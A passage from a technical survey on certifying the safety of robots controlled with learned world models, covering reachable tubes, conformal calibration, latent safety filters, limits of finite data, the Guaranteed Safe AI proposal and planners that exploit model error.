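Because the enclosures are sound, the tube is guaranteed to contain the model's behaviour. Whether it also contains the real system's behaviour depends on $\mathcal D$. Shen and Chou assume a disturbance of a given size. Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2021) estimate a bound on the model error from samples in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*. Two newer methods measure the errors of whole runs and apply split conformal prediction: ReCORS (Ma, Kantaros and colleagues, 2026, *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*) and the Deterministic World Model (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems*).

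| Method | Link to the real system | Probability | Actions | Starting states | Longest horizon given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Chou | Assumed disturbance | None needed within the assumption | A fixed plan or controller | All in a box | 100 steps |
| Knuth and colleagues | Estimated limit on model error | About 93% | Feedback around one plan | One | Unlimited, if the robot can hold its goal position |
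| Ma and colleagues | Measured errors of whole runs | At most 83% | One trained policy | Drawn at random | At least 50 steps |
| Geng and colleagues | Measured errors of whole runs | 95% | One fixed controller | Drawn at random | 20 steps |

#### An assumed disturbance

Shen and Chou's planner encloses the measured state in a box and follows the box through the learned model. They state that the guarantees are "with respect to the learned dynamics", and suggest adding calibrated error bounds in practice. Without such bounds, $\mathcal D$ contains only zero. For the cart with an uncertain start, the horizon would then be 8 steps instead of 4. The calculation would be correct for the model, but the real cart could hit the wall at step 5.

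The method's strength is speed. It took 0.2 seconds to compute a tube over 100 steps of 0.02 seconds for a simulated swarm of six quadrotors with 72 state variables. The tube was on average 1.37 times as wide in position as the sampled one. On a real robot arm pushing a T-shaped block, the planner ran about ten times a second. The planner penalizes plans whose tubes overlap the unsafe set, but it can still select one if every alternative scores worse. An engineer who wants a certificate has to check the selected plan's tube separately.

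Shen and Chou also train models to have small tubes by adding a penalty on tube size to the prediction error. This made the tubes much tighter but the models slightly less accurate. The penalty also favors models that damp differences between states, whether or not the real system does. As a check, Shen and Chou ran 64 sampled starts from each region through the true dynamics, and the tubes' volumes were close to those of the sampled states. This is reassuring for these tasks, but similar volumes don't guarantee that the tubes contain the sampled states.

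#### A tube that stops growing

If a model damps differences strongly enough, its tube stops growing altogether. Thapliyal (2026), in *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models*, proves this for a linear model with state $x_t = Ax_{t-1} + Bu_t$, in which each component of the input $u_t$ may be off by up to $d$. Let $\|A\|_\infty$ be the largest sum of absolute values in any row of $A$. If it is below 1, the half-width $r_t$ of the enclosing box satisfies

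$$r_t \;\le\; \|A\|_\infty^t\, r_0 + d\,\|B\|_\infty\,\frac{1-\|A\|_\infty^t}{1-\|A\|_\infty},$$

and levels off at no more than $d\,\|B\|_\infty/(1-\|A\|_\infty)$. With $\|A\|_\infty = 0.8$, $\|B\|_\infty = 1$ and $d = 0.01$, this limit is 0.05, the same as for the cart with a growth factor of 0.8.

Having $\|A\|_\infty$ below 1 is sufficient for a bounded tube but not necessary, so Thapliyal's statement that the box must grow without limit if $\|A\|_\infty$ is 1 or more is too strong. The vehicle whose position and velocity gaps each shrink to 0.8 of their size at each step has a row sum of 1.8, because velocity feeds into position. With a velocity error of 0.01 per step, its box levels off at 0.05 in velocity and 0.25 in position.

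The theorem covers a small classifier that flags toxic comments, where all that matters is whether altered inputs could change the classifier's own output. Penalising values of $\|A\|_\infty$ above 1 during training raised the share of comments with a certified label from 41% to 59%. For a robot, the same penalty could produce a narrow tube around the wrong behaviour. Suppose the real cart multiplies gaps by 1.2 and training forces the model to multiply them by 0.8. The tube levels off at a total width of 10 centimetres if the model error is at most 1 centimetre throughout. But with these growth factors, as shown earlier, the model can match the real cart to within 1 centimetre only across gaps of up to 5 centimetres. The error must therefore exceed 1 centimetre somewhere in the bar, even if every recorded error is smaller.

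#### An estimated bound on model error

Knuth and colleagues estimated how fast the model error changes from place to place. Let $L_e$ be the Lipschitz constant of the error $f - \hat f$, $b$ the largest distance from any point in a trusted region to the nearest training point, and $e_{\max}$ the largest error at the training points. Everywhere in the region, the error is then at most

$$\epsilon = L_e\, b + e_{\max}.$$

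In the one-variable illustration, $L_e$ is 0.19, $b$ is 0.36 and $e_{\max}$ is 0.12, which gives an $\epsilon$ of about 0.19. The planner keeps the robot inside the trusted region.

Calculating $L_e$ requires knowing $f$, so Knuth and colleagues estimated it from samples. They drew batches of sample pairs, recorded the steepest slope in each batch, and fitted a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima. Their estimate is the distribution's upper limit plus a margin, which they set so that the estimate should be at least the true $L_e$ with probability 0.975. The method needs three such constants. If the three estimates are independent, all of them should be high enough with probability $0.975^3$, or about 93%.

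The robot corrects its course, so their tube does not grow. At each step, a controller measures the state and chooses the action that the learned model predicts will lead to the next planned state. This cancels the old error and leaves only the new one-step error, so the robot stays within $\epsilon$ of the plan. For the cart, the half-width would stay at 1 centimetre with an exact sensor, and at $1.2 \times 2 + 1 = 3.4$ centimetres with a sensor accurate to 2 centimetres.

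Such complete corrections require at least as many independent controls as state variables. The quadrotor in the tests had six of each because its commands set velocities directly, but a quadrotor controlled through its four motors has too few controls. In simulation, none of 500 quadrotor plans around obstacles led to a collision. For a robot arm, the largest deviation in 20 runs was 0.107, just within the bound of 0.111.

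The assurance is false if the samples miss the place where the error changes fastest. The extreme value theorem holds only in the limit of infinitely large batches, and the method assumes that the real system is deterministic. In one arm experiment, Knuth and colleagues estimated the constant from 275 samples in a 14-dimensional space of joint angles and commands. If a joint sticks in a narrow range that no sample reached, the fitted distribution can pass its statistical test and still give a far too low $L_e$.

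#### Measured errors: ReCORS

ReCORS trains a policy and a transition model together, then certifies the policy. From a given starting state, the model produces one rollout, and the tube consists of a ball around each predicted state. Ma and colleagues set the radii using 1,000 trajectories of the true system under the same policy. Each radius is based on the error measured at that step, so the calculation needs no growth factor.

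To account for different starts, they draw 2,000 new starting states and count the share $\hat p$ whose tubes miss the unsafe set. Their theorem bounds the probability that a run from a random start stays safe for the whole horizon:

$$P(\text{safe}) \;\ge\; \left(\hat p - \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_0)}{2N}}\right)(1-\alpha)(1-\delta_0).$$

Here $N$ is the number of new starts, $\alpha$ is the chance that a run leaves its tube, and $\delta_0$ is the chance that the sample of starts is misleading. With $N = 2{,}000$, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\delta_0 = 0.05$, the bound is 82.9% even if every tube misses the unsafe set.

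The theorem assumes that the conformal guarantee holds "for every fixed initial state". Split conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over initial states, which still gives a slightly weaker bound. At most $\alpha$ of all runs leave their tubes, however those runs are distributed over initial states, so one can subtract $\alpha$ from the first factor instead of multiplying it by $1-\alpha$. The bound then falls from 82.9% to 82.6% if every tube passes, and from about 40% to 35% if half of them do.

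On CartPole, a simulated cart that balances a pole, ReCORS had a high certified probability of safety for at least 50 steps, or 2.5 seconds. None of the five comparison methods had a useful guarantee beyond 20 steps. In the drone tests, two of the comparison methods also had long certified horizons, but only because their drones had learned to stay in place.

The number of calibration trajectories can limit the horizon. One version of ReCORS divides the 10% error probability equally among the steps. With 1,000 calibration trajectories, the horizon can be at most 100 steps, because no finite radius has the required coverage for a longer one.

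The certificate becomes unreliable if the policy, the dynamics or the distribution of starts changes after calibration. The CartPole runs started with the pole within 0.05 radians of upright, so the 50 steps do not apply to a pole released at 0.1 radians. ReCORS also assumes that the policy observes the full state exactly.

#### Measured errors: the Deterministic World Model

Geng and colleagues certify a controller that receives only camera images. They assume known equations of motion and replace the camera with a trained network that turns each physical state into a 96 by 96 pixel image. The software encloses the possible states in a star set, which is a zonotope with added linear constraints on $\xi$. It passes this set through the camera network and the controller to get the possible commands, then through the equations of motion to get the next states.

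To allow for errors in the camera network, they compare paired runs of the true and modelled systems. They record the largest distance between each pair over 20 steps and take the 95% conformal quantile of these distances. For a random start, the true path stays within that quantile of the modelled path over the 20 steps with probability at least 95%. Enlarging the tube by the same amount gives a probabilistic guarantee for the true system.

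Allowing for the model's measured errors shrinks the region that can be certified, and the size of the reduction depends on how strongly the system amplifies errors. Geng and colleagues divided the starting region into small cells and identified those from which every sampled run reached the goal. Allowing for the errors reduced the share of these cells that they could certify from 96% to 94% for MountainCar, in which a car has to climb out of a valley, from 93% to 65% for a pendulum, and from 85% to 13% for CartPole. In all three tasks, no sampled run from a certified cell failed.

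The 95% is again an average over the whole starting region. If all starts are equally likely, every run from 180 of CartPole's 3,600 cells could exceed the error bound and the average could still be 95%.

Although the theorem covers the whole path, the published implementation enlarges only the last set. This is enough to show that the system ends in its goal region, but the software would have to enlarge every set to show that the system avoids an obstacle on the way. The guarantee also assumes that the camera works as it did during calibration, so glare or a change of lighting could invalidate it.

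### Working backward from failure

Forward reachability tests one plan or controller at a time, while backward reachability starts from the failure states and finds every state from which no sequence of actions can avoid failure. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, call this set the backward reachable tube. The system can avoid failure forever from any state outside the tube by following a suitable policy.

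Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes both the tube and the policy. Let $\ell(s)$ be a safety margin, such as the distance to a wall, that is negative in failure states. The value $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will have from state $s$ onward if it always takes the best available action. It satisfies

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}.$$

One can solve this by starting with $V = \ell$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side, which extends the horizon by one step each time. For the car 30 metres from a wall at 20 m/s, the best action is full braking, which gives a value of 12.5 metres for a one-second horizon, 0 for two seconds, −7.5 for three and −10 for four. The car has then stopped, so the value stays at −10 for longer horizons. The limiting value function is the barrier function from the earlier example, and the computation finds it without anyone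 guessing its form.

A negative value means failure is unavoidable, and the maximizing action is the safest one. A safety filter can let a planner act freely while $V$ is positive and take over when $V$ is about to reach zero.

The result depends on $f$. If the brakes are weaker than the designer assumed, the computed value can be positive when a crash is already unavoidable. A sound computation for a learned model therefore has to take the worst case over $\mathcal D$ at every step:

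$$V(s) = \min\Big\{\ell(s),\ \max_{a}\,\min_{d \in \mathcal D} V\big(\hat f(s,a) + d\big)\Big\}.$$

### Reachability in latent space

A latent state has far too many variables for an exact solution on a grid. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) replaces each part of the equation with a learned approximation. A world model predicts latent states from camera images, a classifier trained on labelled images provides the margin $\ell$, and reinforcement learning approximates $V$ from the model's rollouts.

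This makes it possible to handle failures that are hard to write as equations. In one simulation, a robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. The value function was already negative at step 14, when the blocks had only begun to tip, while the classifier detected a failure at step 28, when they had fallen. On a real robot, a badly trained policy spilled sweets from an open bag in 73% of lifts without the filter and 26% with it.

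Nakamura and colleagues also tested the filter on a simulated car whose safe set can be computed exactly. The filter wrongly classified 0.3% of all states as safe. In tests from 250 starting states where the exact policy always avoids the obstacle, the filter's policy avoided it from 240. The value function is supposed to cover an unlimited future, but the training rollouts lasted only 25 steps, to keep the model from drifting too far from its data.

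They acknowledge that even an exact solution could assure safety only as far as the training data for the world model and the classifier allow. The latent safe set describes an artificial system that moves as the model predicts and fails when the classifier detects a failure. It describes the robot only to the extent that the robot behaves the same way.

#### When the latent dynamics are wrong

*When World Models Lie* tests a car in simulation on a slippery patch where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. The world model predicts the old speed, so the latent value function responds too late and the car hits an obstacle. Two common warning signals do not prevent the collision. One filter measures disagreement among an ensemble of models, but all the models make the same error, and their disagreement stays below the alarm threshold until the collision. The filter of Huriot and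 colleagues checks whether the value function matches its training target. The value function and target continue to match for several steps because both come from the wrong model.

The gap between the predicted latent state and the one encoded from the next image rose as soon as the car entered the patch. The paper's filter sets a radius from recent gaps and takes the lowest value within that radius of the prediction. In the test, the filter steered the car away in time.

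The accompanying theorem limits how often the gap exceeds the radius. With the settings from a robot-arm simulation, there is a 95% probability that this happens in at most a fraction $0.3 + 17/T$ of the steps in an episode of $T$ steps. For a 100-step episode, the limit is 47 steps. The theorem also assumes that new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, which may not hold once the filter starts to change the robot's actions. The paper therefore makes no formal claim of safety.

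#### When safe and unsafe states share a latent state

A latent state can leave out information that safety depends on, just as the colour images hardly showed the wax's temperature. *Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives an example with two state variables, of which the encoder keeps only $x_1$. Suppose the system is safe while $(1 - x_1) - 0.1\,x_2$ is positive. If $x_1$ stays at 0.5, $x_2$ must stay below 5. If $x_2$ starts at 1 and grows exponentially at a rate of 0.2 per second, it passes 5 after about eight seconds, while the latent state stays the same.

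A latent certificate must therefore hold for the worst hidden state that the system can reach. If $x_2$ never exceeds 3, the margin at $x_1 = 0.5$ is at least 0.2 and a certificate is possible, but no certificate exists if $x_2$ can grow without limit. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) describes two margins that a latent certificate needs, one for errors in the latent dynamics and one for the largest loss of safety between states that share a latent vector. Calculating either margin requires the true state, which a robot with only a camera does not have.

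One proposed filter needs only recorded actions labelled safe or unsafe. A classifier scores each proposed action, and the filter refuses it if the score is above a threshold. Split conformal prediction sets the threshold from the scores of held-out unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with probability at most 5%, for example. This bound holds for any encoder, but a filter on a bad encoder has to refuse many safe actions too. In a visual navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels led to the fewest refusals of safe actions and let the planner reach the most goals.

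The probability applies to a single action, so the risk adds up over an episode. The guarantee holds only if the backup policy keeps the robot safe after a refusal and the unsafe actions that arise in use resemble those in the calibration data.

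## Why finite data cannot give a global guarantee

Huang and colleagues prove that recordings alone can never show that the error set $\mathcal D$ of a reachable tube is large enough. Showing this always requires an assumption about unrecorded states.

### Two carts with identical recordings

Suppose an engineer has a model of the cart, a finite number of recorded steps and a fixed plan. Certification software takes these inputs and either returns a tube or abstains, and the same inputs always produce the same output.

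The plan takes the cart through the 3-metre mark, and the nearest recording is 5 centimetres away. Two carts could behave identically except within 2 centimetres of the mark, where a hidden slope moves one forward by an extra distance $a$ and the other back by the same distance. Both carts fit every recording, so the software returns the same tube for both. Under the plan, they move together until they reach the mark, and one step later they are $2a$ apart. A tube that is correct for both has to contain both positions, so its half-width is at least $a$. The recordings put no limit on $a$, so the software must abstain or return an infinitely wide tube.

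The general proof starts from any smooth model error $r_0$ that fits the data. It picks one state-action pair $z_\tau$ on the resulting path and a smooth bump $\phi$ that equals 1 at $z_\tau$ and 0 outside a small ball around it. The two systems then have the model errors

$$r^{\pm}(z) = r_0(z) \pm a\,\phi(z)\,e_k ,$$

where $e_k$ points along a state variable that matters for safety. No recording and no other step of the path may lie inside the ball.

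Almost every plan meets these conditions. When states vary continuously, there is nearly always a gap, and a micrometre is enough, as in the argument against conditional coverage. The theorem therefore applies to plans in the middle of dense data as well as to plans far from it. To rule out absurd behaviour, such as a cart jumping a metre because it started a micrometre further along, the engineer has to assume something about how abruptly the cart's behaviour can change, and that assumption does not come from the recordings.

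### When the model error is smooth

Suppose the engineer can assume limits on the size of the model error and on its first and second derivatives. A bump in the error then has to rise and fall gently, so the width of the gap between recordings limits its height. In a narrow gap of radius $h$, the greatest possible height is proportional to $h^2$, so halving the radius cuts it to a quarter. Recordings near the plan now help because they narrow the gaps there.

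Whatever difference remains can grow over the rest of the plan. If a difference $a$ arises at step $\tau$, every sound tube has a half-width at the final step $T$ of at least

$$a\,\|P\,G\,e_k\| - C a^2 .$$

$G$ is the product of the Jacobians of the remaining steps, $P$ keeps only the coordinates that matter for safety, and $C$ allows for curvature in the dynamics ($C = 0$ if they are linear). The cart has a growth factor of 1.2 per step, so a possible 1-centimetre difference grows to 2.5 centimetres over five further steps. No other algorithm can return a narrower tube from the same data and assumptions.

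This unavoidable width can be small. Huang and colleagues computed it for 64 combinations of step and state variable in a simulated car. It was positive in every case, but at most about 4 centimetres.

The overall result is a trilemma. A certifier cannot at once be sound for every system that fits the data, return a tube of finite width, and leave the model error unrestricted away from the data. It can have any two of these. Of the methods in the previous sections, those that assume a disturbance set restrict the error, while conformal calibration gives up soundness for every system and covers a randomly drawn case instead.

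### ForeReach: certifying with a supplied bound

Huang and colleagues' own method, ForeReach, restricts the error. The engineer supplies a limit $L$ on how fast each component of the model error can change as each state variable or control changes. For a single variable, this means

$$|r(z) - r(z')| \le L\,|z - z'| .$$

The limit has to come from outside the recordings, for example from equations of motion whose parameters lie in known ranges, because slopes measured between recorded points only suggest a value for it.

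The recordings can still refute $L$. Suppose measurement noise is at most $\sigma$ and the observed errors at two points $z_i$ and $z_j$ are $\tilde r_i$ and $\tilde r_j$. If these errors differ by more than $L\,|z_i - z_j| + 2\sigma$, then $L$ or $\sigma$ is too small. Even if every pair passes this test, $L$ may still fail between the recorded points, because the model error could have a bump steeper than $L$ there without changing any recording.

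If $L$ is correct, each recording limits the error everywhere else:

$$\max_i\big(\tilde r_i - \sigma - L|z - z_i|\big) \;\le\; r(z) \;\le\; \min_i\big(\tilde r_i + \sigma + L|z - z_i|\big).$$

Suppose the cart's model error can change by at most 2 centimetres per metre of track. The engineer measures the error without noise and finds 0.2 centimetres at the 1-metre mark and 1.2 at the 2-metre mark. At 1.5 metres, the first measurement allows −0.8 to 1.2 and the second allows 0.2 to 2.2, so the error is between 0.2 and 1.2. At 5 metres, the same measurements allow anything from −4.8 to 7.2. An error of 3.2 centimetres at the 2-metre mark would have shown that the limit was wrong, because the error would have changed by 3 centimetres in one metre.

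ForeReach computes this range for the whole set of possible states at each step and adds it to the model's prediction. It shifts the tube by the midpoint of the range to correct for any known bias. It abstains if two recordings are inconsistent with $L$, if the tube leaves the region where $L$ applies, if it cannot enclose the model's output in a finite set, or if the tube is too wide for the clearance. It reports the reason for abstaining, so the engineer knows whether to question the limit, collect more data or change the plan.

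### Two benchmarks

Huang and colleagues tested ForeReach over 12 steps on a simulated point mass and a simulated car with six state variables. In each test, some plans stayed in a corridor with recordings and others entered areas without any.

The point-mass experiment compared ForeReach with global calibration, which turns the errors on all recordings into one bound and uses it everywhere. Global calibration certified every plan away from the data, although none of its tubes contained the true path and half of the plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of those plans, but it certified 99.8% of the safe plans in the corridor.

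The car test compared more methods. Regional calibration sets a separate bound for each region, and a Gaussian process is a statistical model that estimates an error and its standard deviation at each point. These are the results with 400 noise-free recordings:

| Method | Tubes containing the true path, away from the data | Safe plans certified, in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| ForeReach | 100% | 98% |
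| Global calibration | 4% | 98% |
| Regional calibration | 90% | 7% |
| Gaussian process, three standard deviations | 10% | 100% |
| Earlier Lipschitz method | 100% | 0% |

ForeReach completed a tube for only 5% of the plans away from the data, and its 100% figure covers only those plans. The other 95% left the region where its limit applied. ForeReach certified none of the plans in either group.

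More data made global calibration worse away from the corridor. Its tubes there contained 42% of the true paths with 25 recordings but only 4% with 400. The extra recordings all came from the corridor, so they narrowed the tubes without adding information about other places.

The location of the data also mattered for plans from a learned policy. ForeReach abstained on 5% of plans in the quarter closest to the data and 96% of plans in the quarter farthest from it. It certified 97% of the safe plans with 400 recordings that followed the policy's usual routes, and 70% with 400 recordings on a fixed grid.

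#### When the supplied bound is false

Huang and colleagues also supplied a limit about 32 times too small, and the recordings did not contradict it. Without measurement noise, ForeReach certified a plan whose true path hit the obstacle. With noise, the tube was wider and ForeReach abstained at step 7, which happened to prevent a false certificate. Even after they halved the limit again, the consistency test rejected it in only 9 of 140 conditions.

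Estimating the limit from the data would not have helped. In a related test, the model error was zero at low speeds and rose steeply above a threshold speed, but all the recordings were below it. So three estimators based on measured slopes, including one like that of Knuth and colleagues, returned a limit of zero.

In the main benchmarks, the limits were correct because Huang and colleagues had written the equations of the "real" systems. They could bound the derivatives by dividing the whole range of speeds and steering angles into small cells. An engineer with a real car has no such equations. Knowing the car's design parameters to within 5% was enough to certify 99% of the safe plans, and knowing them to within 20% was enough to certify 87%. The method also needs a good model to start from, since degrading the car's model by 1.4% reduced the share of certified safe plans to half.

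### How far one sample reaches

In *Certified World Models*, Wang derives a related limit for any learner, however large. Suppose the learner knows only that the real system fits the data exactly and that its output changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. At a distance $D$ from the nearest sample, two such systems can differ by $2LD$, so any prediction is off by at least $LD$ for one of them. A one-step error of at most $\varepsilon$ is therefore guaranteed only within $\varepsilon/L$ of a sample.

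For the cart, with $L = 1.2$ and $\varepsilon = 1$ centimetre, that distance is 8.3 millimetres. Covering a 10-metre track for a single action takes 600 recordings. If speed and action need the same resolution over similar ranges, covering all combinations of position, speed and action takes more than 200 million. A larger network doesn't reduce this number, because the limit depends only on what the data and $L$ rule out.

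A good starting model reduces the number of recordings needed, because the argument then applies to the model's error instead of the full dynamics. If the error changes by at most 2 centimetres per metre, each recording covers half a metre in each direction, and ten are enough for the track. In Huang and colleagues' benchmarks, the full dynamics varied about 18 times as fast as the model error in one case and about 11 times as fast in another.

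### Premises that buy more

#### Known physics and symmetry

We can use physics to rule out variables that do not affect the model error. In the car benchmark, the equations show that the error affects only the heading and depends only on speed and steering angle, so a recording made at one place on the road applies at every other place.

Knowing the form of the error helps even more. If the error is a linear function of the state and controls plus a constant, a few sufficiently varied recordings bound it everywhere. The car has eight state and control variables, so nine recordings can be enough. If no function of this form fits the data, the assumption is wrong, but a good fit does not prove that it holds everywhere.

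A conservation law gives a different kind of guarantee. Suppose the real system conserves energy and the model changes it by at most $\eta$ per step anywhere in a region that neither the system nor the model leaves. Wang shows that the model's error in energy after $T$ steps is then at most $T\eta$, even if the system is chaotic. With $\eta = 0.1$ joules and a tolerance of 5 joules, the horizon is 50 steps. An engineer can check $\eta$ on the model without any recordings. The guarantee does not cover positions, and it does not apply to a machine with friction, which does not conserve mechanical energy.

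Under exact symmetry, as described earlier, the error at one orientation carries over to all others, with no tolerance limiting the range. But recordings cannot establish that the symmetry is exact either. A bump at one unrecorded orientation would break the symmetry without changing the data, so the evidence for exact symmetry has to be physical.

#### Fresh samples of every state and action

The trilemma depends on a gap in the data, and a system with finitely many states can be sampled without leaving one. *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives how many samples this takes when an auditor can put the system in any state and try any action. Because outcomes may be random, the paper measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the true and measured probabilities of any set of next states.

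With $D$ states, $m$ state-action pairs and $n$ fresh samples of each pair, every total variation error is at most

$$a_n = \sqrt{\frac{D\ln 2 + \ln(4m/\alpha)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\alpha$. The proof applies a standard inequality for sample averages to each of the $2^D$ sets of next states. Adding up the chances of failure over all the sets and all the pairs produces the two terms in the numerator.

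With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 state-action pairs. For 95% confidence, the numerator is $6.9 + 8.1 = 15.0$, so about 3,000 samples per pair, or 120,000 in total, are enough to bound the error by 0.05. Because the bounds hold for all pairs at once, they cover any plan, even one that a planner chooses after seeing the data.

Over 10 steps, however, an error of 0.05 per step can add up to 0.5. A plan that never crashes based on the measured frequencies could therefore have a real crash probability of up to 50%. The overlap argument behind the simulation lemma lowers this bound only to 40%. Limiting the total error to 0.05 requires an error of 0.005 per step and a hundred times as many samples, 12 million in all.

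Zhu and colleagues use the bound to decide whether to replace an existing policy. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a horizon of $H$ steps, they require the predicted improvement to exceed $H(H-1)$ times the one-step error. In this example, the improvement must exceed 4.5, and the maximum total reward is 10.

Some of this data requirement is unavoidable. Suppose an existing action succeeds 50% of the time and a new one succeeds either 55% or 45% of the time. Any method needs at least 67 samples of the new action to accept it with 95% probability if it is better and at most 5% probability if it is worse. Halving the 5-point difference between the actions roughly quadruples this minimum.

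The method suits small simulated systems. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the same one-step bound requires about 565 million samples. On a real robot, testing some of the state-action pairs would mean crashing it. Dividing the cart's track into cells would make the number of states finite, but two positions in the same cell could still behave differently, so the engineer would again need a limit like $L$.

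### Guaranteed safe AI

The same problem arises in a much more ambitious proposal. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls for developers of advanced AI systems to provide quantitative safety guarantees. Each guarantee would require a mathematical specification of acceptable effects, a world model that predicts the effects of the AI's outputs, and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or bound the probability that it does not.

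The world model must cover every future effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of outcomes. The error set $\mathcal D$ has the same role in a reachable tube. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the options by how much safety they would provide:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions are implicit in the training data and the system's design |
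| 1 | A trained black-box simulator |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in every possible world |

Most of the learned transition models in the preceding sections are at level 1, and recordings alone cannot support a sound guarantee for them beyond the data. A level 4 model could justify a limit on the error, if anyone could build one for a system of useful size. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that this would take immense computation, and that even perfect physics leaves out facts such as the state of a person's cells, which determines whether a molecule is toxic to that person. At level 5, no specification could guarantee that the cart misses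 the wall, because in some possible world something pushes it there. A specification could still limit the AI's own outputs, such as a controller's force commands.

For models learned from data, one of their suggestions is Bayesian inference, which assigns probabilities to many possible theories and updates them as data arrive. They favour it partly because ordinary machine learning often makes wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Bayesian inference would treat both of the carts with the hidden slope as possible. But both fit the recordings equally well, so the data cannot change their relative probability, which comes entirely from the engineer's prior assumptions.

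One suggestion for handling human behaviour is to specify a set of possible actions and require the verifier to check every one. This is sound if the set is large enough. But if the set allows every oncoming driver to swerve at any moment, staying parked may be the only plan that can be certified for a car.

#### The objection that the world is too complex

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaos and complexity make a sufficiently accurate world model impossible. They reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by the right amount. For example, if the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ per step, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality for $n$ steps with probability at least $(1-p)^n$.

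The hard part is establishing $p$. For 99% safety over 1,000 steps, $p$ has to be about 0.00001. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent test steps without an error. Those steps also have to come from the conditions the AI will encounter, which depend on what the AI does. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves argue that tests cannot provide strong guarantees, because testing relies on the test inputs resembling those in use. That criticism applies equally to tests of a learned world model.

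They also reply that the most worrying scenarios involve an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do that, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a reasonable argument that accurate models can exist, but a guarantee also needs proof that a particular model is accurate. The verifier needs a model that is right about every plan the AI might choose, whereas the AI only needs one that works for the plan it does choose.

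Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. The trilemma supports this, since any method that gives a sound and finite bound must assume something beyond the data. An explicit assumption is easier to examine and challenge, but it may still be false, as with the limit that was 32 times too small.

*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026), a position paper, proposes combining learning and verification. As an agent acts, it would refine a predictive model and build a simpler symbolic one for proofs. It would also measure the error introduced by this simplification and correct the models when reality departs from them. The paper cites earlier work on learning world models with measurable error of this kind. Like any other recordings, measurements at visited states cannot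 by themselves bound the error at unvisited ones. Corrections can improve later certificates, but they come too late if the first departure from the model is a collision.

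## When use departs from the audited conditions

A calibrated horizon covers a new case drawn the same way as the calibration cases. An engineer can freeze a model's weights before the audit, but the model's errors also depend on the states and actions it receives. During the audit, these come from recordings. In use, a planner chooses the actions, which lead to new states, and both can be unlike anything in the recordings.

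The planner also adds the bias mentioned at the outset because it selects the plan with the best prediction, and that prediction tends to be too optimistic.

### One hundred equally good plans

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that all have the same true value. The model's score for each plan is the true value plus an error, and the errors are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The model is unbiased over all the plans. But the highest score belongs to the plan with the largest error, which on average is

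$$\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \cdot 100\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{99}\,dx \approx 2.5$$

standard deviations, where $\varphi$ is the normal density and $\Phi$ the probability of a smaller value. For example, if every plan has a true clearance of 5 centimetres and the errors have a standard deviation of 4, the chosen plan appears to have a clearance of about 15.

The chosen plan's average error grows slowly as the search gets longer, from 3.2 standard deviations for 1,000 plans to 3.9 for 10,000. The effect is smaller if many plans have similar errors or if the plans differ in true value. If the true values vary as much as the errors do, the chosen plan's error averages 1.8 standard deviations, and its true value averages 1.8 standard deviations above the mean. The model has then helped to find a better plan, but it still overstates how good that plan is.

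Now suppose the engineer has a 90% bound for each plan. The bound is 1.28 standard deviations, which an error exceeds with probability 10%. It holds for the chosen plan only if it holds for all 100 plans, which has probability $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000.

This is consistent with the conformal guarantee, which covers a plan drawn the same way as the calibration plans, not the best-looking of 100. Zhu and colleagues give a general limit. If a bound fails in a fraction $\alpha$ of all cases and the system acts on it in a fraction $p$ of them, up to $\alpha/p$ of the cases it acts on can be failures. For example, if the bound fails in 10% of cases and the system acts on it in 20%, up to half of the cases it acts on can be failures.

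### Measurements of planners exploiting model error

*CriticJEPA* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Eight plans from each of three sources were run from each of 300 saved simulator states. The study compared the real distance to the current subgoal with the distance predicted by a single frozen model, which was the same for all plans. Distances are squared and in latent units, and overrating is the real distance minus the predicted distance.

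| Source of the plans | Average overrating | Rank correlation, predicted and real | Real distance of the plan the model picked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions | 1.9 | +0.41 | 30.1 |
| Gradient search on the model | 17.4 | −0.03 | 24.3 |
| A generator trained on recordings | 1.2 | +0.28 | 23.0 |

The model overrated the searched plans nine times as much as an audit on recorded actions would have shown. The searched plans still ended closer to the subgoal than the recorded ones, but the model could no longer be used to pick the best of them. In a separate test, the real distance fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 search steps and was 23.4 after 90, while the overrating rose from 8.6 to 16.7.

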